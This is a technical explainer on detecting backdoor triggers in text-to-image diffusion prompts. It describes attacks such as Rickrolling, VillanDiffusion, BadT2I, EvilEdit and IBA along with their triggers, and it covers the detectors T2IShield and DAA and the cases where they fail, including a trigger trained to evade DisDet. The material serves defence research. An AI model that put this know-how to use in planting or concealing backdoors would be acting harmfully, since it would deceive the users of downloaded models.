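# Detecting Backdoor Triggers in Text-to-Image Prompts at Inference Time

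## Text-to-image backdoors and the defender's task

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Training one takes enormous datasets and a lot of computing power, so most people who use one download it from a public repository such as Hugging Face or rent access to someone else's copy. Either way, they rely on strangers to have produced the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

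A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model's weights and that stays inactive until a trigger appears in the prompt. The trigger can be a character, a word, a phrase or a form of sentence. The target is what the attacker wants the model to draw, which can be a whole picture, a style, an object or a small patch. On clean prompts, which lack the trigger, the model works as its users expect. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) describes a user who downloads a model, measures its picture quality with standard scores, and accepts it if the scores match those of a model without a backdoor. A well-made backdoor passes this check because the scores come from clean inputs.

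In a harmless example from *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) altered a model so that a prompt about boats on a lake produces pictures of the singer Rick Astley when a Cyrillic o replaces the Latin one. The two letters look identical on a screen, but software treats them as different characters because they have different Unicode numbers. A user could send a triggered prompt without knowing it, for instance after pasting in wording from a malicious prompt-improvement tool. An attacker might also type the trigger on purpose. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) describes an innocent-looking sentence that passes a pornography filter and produces a pornographic picture.

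*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) divides defenses into three levels. Training-level methods try to stop a model from learning the backdoor, model-level methods look for it in the finished model, and input-level methods handle prompts one at a time as they arrive. Someone who downloads a finished model cannot control its training, and searching it for every possible trigger is a huge task. That leaves input-level methods, which either screen prompts for triggers or rewrite them so that triggers fail.

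### From prompt to picture

Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion, an openly released series of models. Its main parts are a text encoder, a denoising network, and an image encoder and decoder that convert between images and a compressed form called the latent.

To process the prompt "a boat on a lake", the software first puts the text in lower case, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and pads the list to the 77-token limit. The text encoder, usually taken from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, then converts the tokens into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning in context.

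The picture itself begins as random noise in the latent. The denoising network looks at the noisy latent and the embeddings, predicts which part is noise, and removes some of it. Each such pass is a denoising step, and a picture typically takes 25 to 50 of them, sometimes 100. At every step the network makes its prediction twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and combines the two:

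prediction = ε(empty) + s · (ε(prompt) − ε(empty))

Here ε is the predicted noise and s ≥ 1 is the guidance scale. A larger s amplifies the difference the prompt makes, including the effect of a trigger. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels.

The words reach the picture through cross-attention, a calculation inside the denoising network:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

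Q (the queries) holds one row for each region of the unfinished picture. K (the keys) and V (the values) each hold one row for each token, computed from the token's embedding. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives a score for every pairing of a region with a token. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of each query and key, keeps long rows from inflating the scores. Softmax turns each region's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying these weights by V gives each region a weighted average of the tokens' values. If a region has a weight of 0.7 on "boat", 0.2 on "lake" and 0.1 on everything else, what happens there in the next layer depends mostly on "boat".

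A token's cross-attention map is the set of weights for that token, laid out as a grid over the picture. The *T2IShield* detector (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) averages each token's map over 50 denoising steps. On a clean prompt, the map for "boat" tends to be strong where the boat is, and each word's map has its own shape. Several detectors are based on the suspicion that a trigger disturbs this pattern.

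### The attack families

An attacker can tamper with the text encoder or the denoising network. A tampered text encoder produces embeddings for a different prompt, and an untampered denoising network then generates an image matching that prompt. If the attacker tampers with the denoising network instead, the embeddings can be normal, and the image goes wrong during denoising. A defence that inspects only one of these components can therefore miss attacks on the other.

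The families below recur throughout the tests of detectors.

- Rickrolling, the attack of Struppek and colleagues, alters the text encoder. In its whole-prompt version the trigger replaces the entire description with the attacker's; in its attribute version the description survives and only something like the style changes.
- VillanDiffusion leaves the text encoder untouched. Chou and colleagues present it as the first demonstration that a text trigger can work that way, and as Wang and colleagues describe it, the backdoor sits in LoRA weights, a small add-on that adjusts a large model.
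- BadT2I, from the 2023 paper by Zhai and colleagues, gets into the denoising network through manipulated pairs of pictures and captions. It has versions that add a patch, swap an object or change the style.
- Personalization backdoors misuse techniques that let a user teach a model a new word from a few pictures. The attacker ties the new word, or a pair of words, to the wrong object.
- EvilEdit changes weight matrices in the denoising network directly, without any training.
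- IBA uses a sentence structure as its trigger, so the prompt contains no odd word for a detector to find. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* reports that earlier input-level defences deteriorate substantially against it.

The table lists the specific versions that Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) used to test their detector, NaviT2I, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*. Their test set predates IBA.

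| Attack | Where it sits | Trigger in the tests | Target | How much of the picture changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole-prompt | Text encoder | An Odia character that resembles o | A whale leaping out of the water | All of it |
| Rickrolling, attribute | Text encoder | An Odia character that resembles O | The look of a Rembrandt painting | Style |
| VillanDiffusion | LoRA add-on to the denoising network | "kitty" or "mignneko" | A picture of a hacker | All of it |
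| BadT2I, patch version | Denoising network | An invisible zero-width space, or "I like this photo." | A fixed patch | A small area |
| Personalization | Embedding of a new word | "* car" | A chow chow dog | One object |
| EvilEdit | Edited weights in the denoising network | "beautiful cat" | A zebra in place of the cat | One object |

The last column matters because some detectors assume trigger dominance, meaning that a trigger decides the output whatever else the prompt says. VillanDiffusion fits this assumption well. *BlackMirror* (2026), a paper on a detector that compares pictures with prompts, tested "kitty" and "latte" in a range of sentences and reports that the backdoor worked in all of them. With EvilEdit, by contrast, the street, the weather and the other animals in the prompt can all appear as the user asked.

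*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) also tests two newer attacks, MasqLoRA (trigger "cool car") and STEBA (trigger "A Object:"). It uses 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack, and its models range from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to version 3.5, which replaces the older U-Net denoising network with a transformer. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) sorts existing triggers into word-level and syntax-level ones and proposes a third kind, in which the trigger is a meaning, so differently worded prompts with that meaning would all activate the backdoor. The paper argues that detectors that look for a trigger token will struggle against this kind of attack. This is a claim about the paper's own attack, but the reasoning is plausible, because masking one word of a sentence need not remove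 the sentence's meaning.

### Two defenders, and a check that does not carry over

Defenders differ in what they can see. A white-box defender runs the model on their own machines and can read its weights, its attention maps and the values inside its layers. Wang and colleagues assume a white-box defender who does not know whether the model has a backdoor but can inspect and patch its parameters. In the NaviT2I paper, Zhai and colleagues add that the defender probably has little computing power and only a limited number of clean prompts for comparison. Both descriptions fit a small company that runs a downloaded model for its website.

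A black-box defender sees only prompts and the pictures the model returns. In *UFID*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe a customer who reaches the model through a paid interface and wants a firewall that rejects triggered prompts. Such a defender can send altered versions of a prompt and compare the results, but must wait for the model to finish each picture, whereas a white-box defender can stop after a single denoising step. Guan and colleagues point out that the defender also cannot simply look for one fixed image, because a backdoor's target may be any member of a class, such as cats, or an abstract quality, such as eroticism. However, a black-box method needs no access to the model's internals, and a white-box defender can use it too.

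Older work that inspects the starting noise is of little help to either defender. Early research on diffusion backdoors studied unconditional models, which take no prompt and turn random noise into an image, such as a face, so the trigger has to go into the noise. The attacker feeds the model a blend, (1 − γ)δ + γε, where δ is a fixed pattern, ε is Gaussian noise (random values that follow the bell curve) and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions.

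Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *DisDet*, observed that this blend no longer has the statistics of Gaussian noise. Their detector compares a histogram of the incoming noise values with a histogram of clean noise, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Two clean samples also differ slightly by chance, so the threshold is the average distance for clean noise plus three standard deviations. They report that this threshold accepts more than 99.8% of clean noise. The detector caught 100% of the triggers from earlier attacks. Sui and colleagues then trained a trigger to stay under the threshold, and nearly all of the poisoned noise went undetected.

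Even defenses that succeed against triggers in the initial noise do not help against text triggers. An attacker who swaps a letter in the prompt does not change the random noise from which the image is generated, so the noise is as clean as it would be for any other prompt. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason DisDet fails on text-to-image models. Zhai and colleagues note that methods that try to reconstruct a trigger from the noise also fail, because the trigger consists of tokens.

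DisDet could also check its input against the known formula for Gaussian noise and treat any departure as suspect. Clean prompts have no such formula, because people write in many languages, misspell words, invent names and paste in odd characters. A defender therefore has to learn the normal range of scores from a reference set of clean prompts, or find some sign within the single prompt, such as one token that affects the model far more than its neighbours do.

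### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 prompts, half of them triggered, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts | 430 | 70 | 500 |
| Clean prompts | 40 | 460 | 500 |

Recall is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags, here 430 of 500, or 86%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger, here 430 of 470, or about 91%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean prompts that the detector flags, here 40 of 500, or 8%. Accuracy is the share of all prompts that the detector classifies correctly, here 430 triggered plus 460 clean out of 1,000, or 89%. Some papers, including T2IShield, instead report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall (here about 89%).

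An even split between clean and triggered prompts is common in this research. For most of their attacks, Zhai and colleagues took 1,000 captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and inserted triggers into half. Random guessing is 50% accurate on such a set. Precision falls when triggers are rarer, but recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on the split.

All these numbers also depend on a threshold. A detector usually gives each prompt a suspicion score and flags those above some cut-off. A higher cut-off flags fewer clean prompts but misses more triggers. AUROC avoids the need to pick a cut-off by measuring the chance that the detector scores a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 100% means perfect ranking and 50% means guessing. A value far below 50% means that the detector tends to score clean prompts as more suspicious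 than triggered ones. When Zhai and colleagues tried BadActs, a detector designed for text classifiers, on the invisible-character version of BadT2I, its AUROC was 2.0% because triggered prompts produced more regular internal values than clean ones. Even with a high AUROC, the defender must still choose a good cut-off in advance, without having seen the attack.

A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's target. It is less clear-cut for pictures than for a classifier's labels. Struppek and colleagues warn that success with generated images is partly a matter of quality, since someone has to decide whether a picture looks enough like a Rembrandt to count. The rate also needs to be reported alongside the share of clean prompts that produce the target by accident. In the NaviT2I experiments, the invisible character worked on 97.8% of triggered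 prompts and never produced the target on clean ones. The sentence "I like this photo." worked every time, but the patch also appeared for 7.0% of clean prompts, which makes the backdoor easier to notice.

Triggers that fail complicate the detection scores. EvilEdit and the personalization backdoor worked less reliably on MS-COCO captions, so Zhai and colleagues kept only triggered prompts that produced the target. Their results for these two attacks therefore measure detection of successful triggers, which are the ones a defender most needs to stop. For a defence that rewrites every prompt and flags nothing, the main measure is the attack success rate after rewriting, alongside how well the pictures still match what users asked for, because recall and precision do not apply.

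## T2IShield: triggers that take over the attention maps

T2IShield examines a model's cross-attention maps as it generates an image and flags a prompt when the maps for different words are too similar. Wang and colleagues present it as the first method for detecting triggered prompts in text-to-image models. After flagging a prompt, T2IShield searches for the trigger word, then edits the model so that the word no longer works as a trigger.

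### Why a trigger might leave a trace

Wang and colleagues start from the intuition that a trigger must suppress the other tokens in a prompt to impose its own content. For example, if an attacker wants the prompt "a boat on a lake at sunset" to produce a picture filled by a whale, "boat" and "lake" have to lose their influence on the image.

The way attackers train their models supports the idea. For the whole-prompt version of Rickrolling, Struppek and colleagues make two copies of the text encoder and alter only one of them. They insert the trigger t into many training sentences v and adjust the altered encoder Ẽ to reduce this quantity:

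loss = average over all v of d(E(y), Ẽ(v ⊕ t))

Here E is the untouched encoder, y is the target prompt, ⊕ inserts the trigger, and d measures the distance between two embeddings. Because y stays the same while the sentence v changes across examples, training favours an encoder that discards whatever v described. A second loss term keeps the embeddings of clean prompts close to the original ones, which confines this behaviour to triggered prompts.

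VillanDiffusion does something similar in the denoising network. Chou and colleagues train the network to produce the matching picture for each clean caption and one fixed target picture for every caption containing the trigger. Because the trigger is the only thing the triggered captions share, the network has to learn to rely on it and ignore the rest of the caption.

The way attention is calculated is another reason to expect a trace. A token's map is strong only where the unfinished picture matches the token's key. Once the picture starts to turn into a whale, no region looks like a boat, so the map for "boat" should lose its usual shape, as should the map for "lake". This would happen even if the attacker left the keys unchanged. To avoid it, an attacker would have to let the picture follow more of the user's prompt and accept a less complete version of the target.

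Prompt length also provides some indirect evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested two later attention-based detectors on Rickrolling prompts of different lengths. Both detectors did better on longer prompts, with F1 and AUROC close to 100% above 60 tokens. The researchers speculate that a trigger in a long prompt has to influence the other tokens more strongly. But a longer prompt also gives a detector more maps to average, which could make its scores steadier for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

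These arguments make similar maps plausible but don't prove that they must occur. Neither attack's training loss contains a term for attention maps. A perfectly trained Rickrolling encoder would give a triggered prompt the embeddings of the target prompt, and the maps for "whale" and "water" would not have to resemble each other.

The main evidence therefore comes from Wang and colleagues' visual comparison of the maps for three versions of the prompt "blonde man with glasses near beach". In the clean version, each word's map had its own shape. When they added the trigger Ѵ, a Cyrillic letter that resembles V, in a model with a Rickrolling backdoor, the other words' maps took on the shape and strength of the trigger's map. In a VillanDiffusion model with the trigger "latte", the maps again had similar shapes, but their strength varied from word to word. Wang and colleagues named this effect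 assimilation because the trigger makes the other tokens' maps resemble its own.

### FTT: measuring how far the maps spread

The simpler of T2IShield's two detectors is Frobenius Norm Threshold Truncation (FTT). It works as follows:

1. Generate the picture in 50 denoising steps and average each token's map over those steps. Call the result for token i M⁽ⁱ⁾.
2. Average the maps of all L tokens, region by region, to get a mean map M̄.
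3. For each token, subtract the mean map from its own map, square the differences, add them up over all regions and take the square root. This is the Frobenius norm, the ordinary formula for distance applied to a grid of numbers.
4. Average the L distances to get the score F.

In symbols:

F = (1/L) Σᵢ √( Σₓ Σᵧ (M⁽ⁱ⁾ₓᵧ − M̄ₓᵧ)² )

FTT flags the prompt if F is below 2.5. A low score means the maps lie close to their mean and therefore look alike. Dividing by L keeps a long prompt from getting a high score just because it has more tokens.

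In an invented example of the calculation, the prompt has three tokens, "moon", "boat" and "lake", and the picture has four regions. The moon is at the top left, the boat at the top right, and the lake along the bottom. In each region, the weights of the three tokens add up to 0.9. The remaining 0.1 goes to the tokens that mark the start and end of the prompt, which the example leaves out.

| Clean prompt | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Distance from mean |
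|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moon | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| boat | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| lake | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Mean map | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | |

The map for "moon" differs from the mean by 0.4, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. The squares of these differences add up to 0.28, so the map's distance from the mean is √0.28 ≈ 0.53. Averaging the three distances gives F = (0.53 + 0.53 + 0.63)/3 ≈ 0.56.

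If an attacker has altered a letter in "lake" and the target appears on the left side of the picture, the other two tokens' attention maps come to resemble the trigger's.

| Triggered prompt | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moon | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| boat | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| lake (trigger) | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
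| Mean map | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |

The score drops to (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.04)/3 ≈ 0.027, about a twentieth of the clean score. The threshold of 2.5 does not apply to maps this small because real maps have many more regions to add up. The 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues reruns FTT with the same threshold on maps of 16 × 16 regions. At that size, a distance of 2.5 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.16 per region.

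To find the threshold, Wang and colleagues calculated F for 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts. The clean ones came from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts by real users, and the triggered ones were clean prompts with a trigger added or substituted. A threshold of 2.5 gave the best average F1 across the two attacks. The triggered scores formed two humps, a lower one for Rickrolling and a higher one for VillanDiffusion, and overlapped considerably with the clean scores.

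### CDA: looking at how the maps vary

FTT reduces all the maps to one number, so it cannot tell whether they differ in shape or only in strength. The difference matters for VillanDiffusion, where the shapes are alike but the strengths vary. Here is a third invented prompt, in which "latte" is the trigger:

| Triggered prompt | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Distance from mean |
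|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moon | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| boat | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| latte (trigger) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Mean map | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | |

All three maps have exactly the same pattern, twice as strong on the left as on the right. Yet F is about 0.32, more than half the clean score and about 12 times the score of the other triggered prompt. A threshold high enough to flag this prompt would also flag more clean prompts.

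The second detector, Covariance Discriminant Analysis (CDA), keeps more information about how the maps vary. It starts with the same averaged maps and then takes these steps:

1. Flatten each map, turning its grid of D × D regions into a list of D² numbers.
2. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, to reduce each list to 20 numbers.
3. Calculate the covariance matrix of the reduced lists. If sᵢ is the list for token i and s̄ is the average list, the matrix is C = (1/(L − 1)) Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(sᵢ − s̄)ᵀ. Its entries record how strongly each pair of the 20 numbers varies together from token to token.
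4. Take the matrix logarithm of C.
5. Classify the result with linear discriminant analysis. This method learns a weighted sum of the matrix entries that pushes the clean and triggered training examples as far apart as possible while keeping each group compact.

The covariance matrix is 20 × 20 however many tokens the prompt has, so one classifier can handle prompts of any length. Wang and colleagues chose 20 by experiment. They reasoned that fewer dimensions would lose useful information and more would add noise.

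The logarithm is there because covariance matrices form a curved space, and a classifier that draws straight boundaries is not suited to it. To compute the logarithm, CDA splits the matrix into directions, given by U, and the amount of variation along each direction, given by the eigenvalues on the diagonal of Σ. It then takes the logarithm of each eigenvalue and puts the matrix back together:

C = UΣUᵀ, log(C) = U log(Σ) Uᵀ

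The toy maps are small enough to compute the covariance matrix without first reducing them to 20 numbers. For the clean prompt, the matrix has two eigenvalues above zero, 0.30 and 0.18, so the maps vary in two independent ways. For the "latte" prompt, only one eigenvalue is above zero, about 0.18, because the maps differ only in how strongly they show a single pattern. Its second eigenvalue is 0, which has no logarithm, so a program has to add a small constant before taking logarithms. With 0.001 added, the logarithm of the second eigenvalue is about −1.7 for the clean prompt and −6.9 for the triggered one. A classifier can easily separate these values, even though the two prompts' FTT scores were fairly close.

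Real prompts also need such a constant when they are short, because L maps can produce at most L − 1 positive eigenvalues. A more serious disadvantage of CDA is that its classifier must be trained on triggered prompts as well as clean ones. FTT has no classifier to train, although Wang and colleagues used triggered prompts to choose its threshold.

### How well the two detectors worked

Wang and colleagues tested T2IShield on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They planted eight Rickrolling backdoors and eight VillanDiffusion backdoors, then divided the 16 triggers equally between training and testing. Each half of the experiment used 3,000 triggered and 3,000 clean prompts. The targets also differed between the halves, so a detector could not succeed by memorising a trigger or a particular target picture. Wang and colleagues report these averages for the test triggers:

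| Attack | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | FTT | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| Rickrolling | CDA | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| VillanDiffusion | FTT | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% |
| VillanDiffusion | CDA | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% |

Averaged over both attacks, CDA's F1 is 88.9% and FTT's is 86.5%. Wang and colleagues call CDA more robust because it does much better on VillanDiffusion. On Rickrolling, however, FTT misses far fewer triggers. The largest gap is for an Odia character that resembles o, where FTT caught 96% of triggered prompts and CDA caught 78%. Both detectors add only milliseconds to image generation.

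Results also vary between triggers from the same family. Among the VillanDiffusion triggers, both detectors did best on "kitty", with an F1 of 83.7% for FTT and 93.3% for CDA, and worst on "anonymous", with 73.3% and 77.9%. Each family has only four test triggers, so a different selection could have moved the averages by several points.

Wang and colleagues attribute the lower scores on VillanDiffusion to its attention maps, which vary in strength and so look more like those of clean prompts. The maps probably vary because VillanDiffusion doesn't alter the text encoder. "Man" and "glasses" still reach the denoising network with ordinary embeddings, and the network may keep some of its normal response to each word.

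Chou and colleagues found further evidence that the untouched encoder limits their attack when they measured how similar a caption's embeddings were with and without the trigger. The more similar the two embeddings were, the less reliably the network distinguished them, until it drew the target about as often for clean captions as for triggered ones. The made-up word "mignneko" changed the embeddings enough to work well on both of their datasets, celebrity faces and Pokémon, while "anonymous" worked well only on the faces.

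The uneven maps cannot fully explain FTT's poorer performance, though. If triggered prompts merely looked more like clean ones, a fixed threshold should miss more of them, and recall should fall. Recall barely changed between the two attacks, but precision fell from 92.5% to 66.1%, so clean prompts made up a much larger share of the alarms. Unless the VillanDiffusion tests contained proportionally more clean prompts, the clean prompts must also have received lower scores on those models.

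Fine-tuning could have caused this. Wang and colleagues trained their VillanDiffusion add-ons on the celebrity faces, then tested them with DiffusionDB prompts, which real users wrote for all sorts of pictures. The add-ons may have changed how the model distributes attention for every prompt, even those without a trigger. If so, a defender should set the FTT threshold using clean prompts run through the suspect model, rather than assume that 2.5 suits every model.

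The test covers two attack families on one base model. Wang and colleagues also trained on one family and tested on the other, with F1 scores from 77.5% to 94.7%, but both families are designed to make the trigger override the rest of the prompt. Their 2025 paper reports that FTT and CDA do much worse on newer attacks that reduce assimilation.

### Finding the trigger by cutting the prompt in half

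FTT and CDA can flag a prompt as suspicious, but they do not identify the trigger. To find it, T2IShield splits the prompt in half and generates an image from each half separately. Wang and colleagues assume that the half containing the trigger will still produce the target and the other half will not.

Take the prompt "a blonde man with glasses near beach Ѵ" and count each word as one token. The full prompt produces the attacker's target, and the search compares every new picture with that first one:

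1. "a blonde man with" gives a picture of a man, which does not match. "glasses near beach Ѵ" gives the target, so the search continues there.
2. "glasses near" does not match, but "beach Ѵ" does.
3. "beach" does not match, but "Ѵ" does. Only one token is left, so the search returns it as the trigger.

This search needed six extra pictures. It would have needed three if the trigger had come first, because the algorithm tries the second half only when the first half fails to match. Each round halves the number of remaining tokens, so a prompt of 64 tokens needs at most 12 extra pictures. That is manageable for a few suspicious prompts, but Wang and colleagues consider it too slow to run on every prompt.

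The same search is also a second check on the alarm. If neither half of the prompt produces a picture similar to the original, the algorithm treats the prompt as clean. A clean prompt for a man with glasses near a beach should often pass this way, since neither half describes the whole scene. The check is probably less reliable for a prompt such as "a photo of a cat", because the half containing "cat" may well produce a similar picture, and so may "cat" alone. The algorithm would then report a harmless word as the trigger.

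The search therefore depends heavily on how similarity is measured and where the threshold is set. Wang and colleagues compared two image models for measuring similarity, CLIP and DINOv2, at five thresholds each, using 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts. CLIP did better at every threshold and did best at 0.85, where the search reached an F1 of about 86%. They suggest that CLIP suits the task because Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder to guide image generation.

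In these experiments, the search continued until one token remained, which assumes that the trigger is a single token. The search can fail on a two-word trigger such as EvilEdit's "beautiful cat". If a cut falls between the two words, neither half contains the whole trigger, so neither produces the target. The algorithm then classifies the prompt as benign, even though the first check had correctly flagged it. The algorithm has a setting for trigger length, but stopping at two tokens would not help if an earlier cut had already separated the two words. The search is even less suited to a trigger that is a sentence structure, as in IBA, because cutting the sentence destroys the structure.

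If the search finds the trigger, the defender can disable it permanently. T2IShield uses existing tools for editing what a model associates with a word to make the trigger's representation match that of an empty prompt. Wang and colleagues tried two such tools on 16 triggers, with 100 prompts for each. Refact, which edits the text encoder, reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 1%. UCE, which edits the cross-attention layers, reduced it to 20% on average, but the triggers "coffee", "mignneko" and "kitty" still worked every time.

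Refact also did more to restore the pictures users had asked for. Wang and colleagues used CLIP to compare the pictures from triggered prompts with those from the same prompts without the trigger. The average similarity was 0.52 before editing, 0.85 after Refact and only 0.53 after UCE. UCE often stopped the target from appearing but damaged the picture. Refact worked on the VillanDiffusion triggers too. That backdoor is in the denoising network, but it isn't activated once the text encoder no longer passes on a recognisable trigger.

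## Attention followed over time and word by word

T2IShield's comparison of averaged attention maps works poorly on a backdoor such as EvilEdit, which changes only one object. *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) shows the maps for one such prompt. Each word's map keeps its own shape, much as in a clean prompt, and the only oddity is that the map for the trigger "beautiful cat" highlights a zebra.

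Two methods from 2025 still look for triggers in cross-attention, but don't rely on a single averaged set of maps. Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA), from the T2IShield team of Wang and colleagues, tracks the maps across denoising steps. GrainPS, from Xu and colleagues, checks whether each word in the prompt distorts the meaning of the objects the prompt names.

In one backdoor that Wang and colleagues tested, EvilEdit ties the phrase "tq dog" to a zebra in the model. If the backdoor works, a user who enters "a tq dog on a beach" gets an image of a zebra on a beach.

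### The end-of-prompt token

The software that splits a prompt into tokens also adds a marker before the first word and another, the end-of-prompt token, after the last. CLIP's text encoder computes each token's embedding from that token and the ones before it, so the embedding of "dog" can reflect "tq", which comes earlier, but not "beach", which comes later. The end-of-prompt token has no meaning of its own, but its embedding can reflect the whole prompt because it comes after every word, so researchers treat that embedding as a summary of the prompt.

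The end-of-prompt token, which summarizes the prompt, has a cross-attention map at every denoising step, like any other token. Wang and colleagues argue that on a clean prompt, attention starts on this token and gradually moves to the important words, so the token's map changes faster than the other maps do on average. On a triggered prompt, they say, attention spreads to the other words more slowly because the attacker has forced the model to learn one specific pattern.

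They base this on 1,500 clean and 1,500 triggered prompts for a Rickrolling backdoor. At each step, they took the change in the end-of-prompt token's map and subtracted the average change in the other maps. They then reduced the results to two dimensions and plotted the average path over the 50 steps. The points for triggered prompts lay closer together, so the map was changing more slowly. The plot shows this pattern for Rickrolling, but the explanation for it is still an intuition.

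### DAA-I: each map on its own

The simpler version of the method, DAA-I, treats the maps as independent of one another. For token i, it measures how far the map moves between step t and the next step:

ΔIᵢ(t) = ‖Mᵢ(t + 1) − Mᵢ(t)‖

Here Mᵢ(t) is the token's map at step t, and the double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the same distance formula that FTT uses. DAA-I then compares the end-of-prompt token, which is token number L, with the average of the L − 1 tokens before it, and adds up the differences over a few steps:

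DAA-I = Σₜ [ ΔI_L(t) − (1/(L − 1)) Σᵢ ΔIᵢ(t) ]

The window starts at step 3 and spans two steps. DAA-I flags the prompt if the score is 0.00048 or lower. Subtracting the average matters because some pictures change faster than others in every region, with or without a trigger.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that for the clean prompt "a dog on a beach" the end-of-prompt token's map moves by 0.0050 in total during the window, and the other maps move by 0.0038 on average. The score is the difference, 0.0012, so the prompt passes. With "tq" added, the end-of-prompt token's map might move by only 0.0040 while the others average 0.0041. The score drops to −0.0001, and DAA-I flags the prompt.

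Real scores overlap more than this. Wang and colleagues plotted the scores of 5,700 clean prompts and 5,700 triggered prompts from five attacks. Most triggered prompts scored below zero and most clean prompts scored above it. Of the five attacks, EvilEdit and BadT2I had scores closest to those of clean prompts.

### DAA-S: maps linked in a graph

DAA-I ignores the relations between maps. If the maps for "tq" and "dog" both settle on the animal, that has no effect on the score beyond the speed at which each one moves. The second version, DAA-S, takes such similarities into account by treating the tokens as points in a graph and connecting every pair. The strength of a connection depends on how alike the two maps are at that step:

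Wᵢⱼ = (d_max − dᵢⱼ) / (d_max − d_min)

The distance dᵢⱼ is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the maps of tokens i and j, and d_max and d_min are the largest and smallest such distances in the prompt. The most similar pair gets a weight of 1 and the least similar a weight of 0.

Each token also has a state, a single number x that changes over time. DAA-S describes all the states together with the equation

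Ẋ = FX + cAX

where X is the list of states and Ẋ is their rate of change. The matrix F holds one stability value γ for each token, A holds the connection weights, and c sets how strongly the tokens influence one another. The diagonal entries of A make each of its rows add up to zero, so for a single token the equation becomes:

ẋᵢ = γᵢxᵢ + c Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

The first term pulls the token's state towards zero because γ is negative (−1 for most tokens and −10 for the end-of-prompt token). The second term pulls the state towards the states of tokens with similar maps. DAA-S solves the equation numerically and uses the change in each state, Δxᵢ, where DAA-I uses the change in each map. Its window starts at step 1 and spans five steps, and its threshold is 0.00150.

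A small calculation illustrates what the graph adds. Let c be 1, let the end-of-prompt token have a state of 0.5, and let three other tokens have a state of 1. If the end-of-prompt token's map closely resembles the other three, with weights of 0.8, its state changes at a rate of −10 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = −3.8. If the maps have little in common and the weights are 0.2, the rate is −4.7. DAA-S thus tracks over time the resemblance between maps that T2IShield originally used as a clue.

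Wang and colleagues also prove that the system is stable. When every γ is negative, the states always settle towards zero rather than growing without limit. Whether clean and triggered prompts get different scores is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

### How well DAA worked

Wang and colleagues used 30 backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, six for each of five attacks. For each attack, they chose the windows and thresholds on four versions and tested on the other two. They made the clean prompts by removing the triggers from the triggered ones. To exclude failed attacks, they kept a triggered prompt only if CLIP and BLIP, another image-and-text model, both rated the picture as closer to the attacker's target than to the prompt. This left 6,500 triggered and 6,500 clean prompts for training and testing combined.

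| Attack | DAA-I, F1 | DAA-S, F1 | DAA-I, AUROC | DAA-S, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 95.7% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| VillanDiffusion | 95.2% | 96.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| EvilEdit | 75.3% | 74.8% | 78.1% | 80.2% |
| IBA | 56.7% | 66.7% | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| BadT2I, object version | 50.0% | 60.5% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| Average | 74.6% | 79.5% | 86.2% | 87.7% |

FTT, the better of T2IShield's two detectors on these prompts, averaged an F1 of 41.5% and an AUROC of 80.0%. The F1 gap overstates DAA's advantage because FTT kept its old threshold of 2.5, whereas DAA's thresholds came from training prompts with the same five kinds of attack. On IBA, FTT had an F1 below 1% but an AUROC of 94.1%, so it ranked the prompts well but its threshold was in the wrong place. The clearest gain from following attention over time is on EvilEdit, where FTT and CDA had AUROCs of 57% and 64%.

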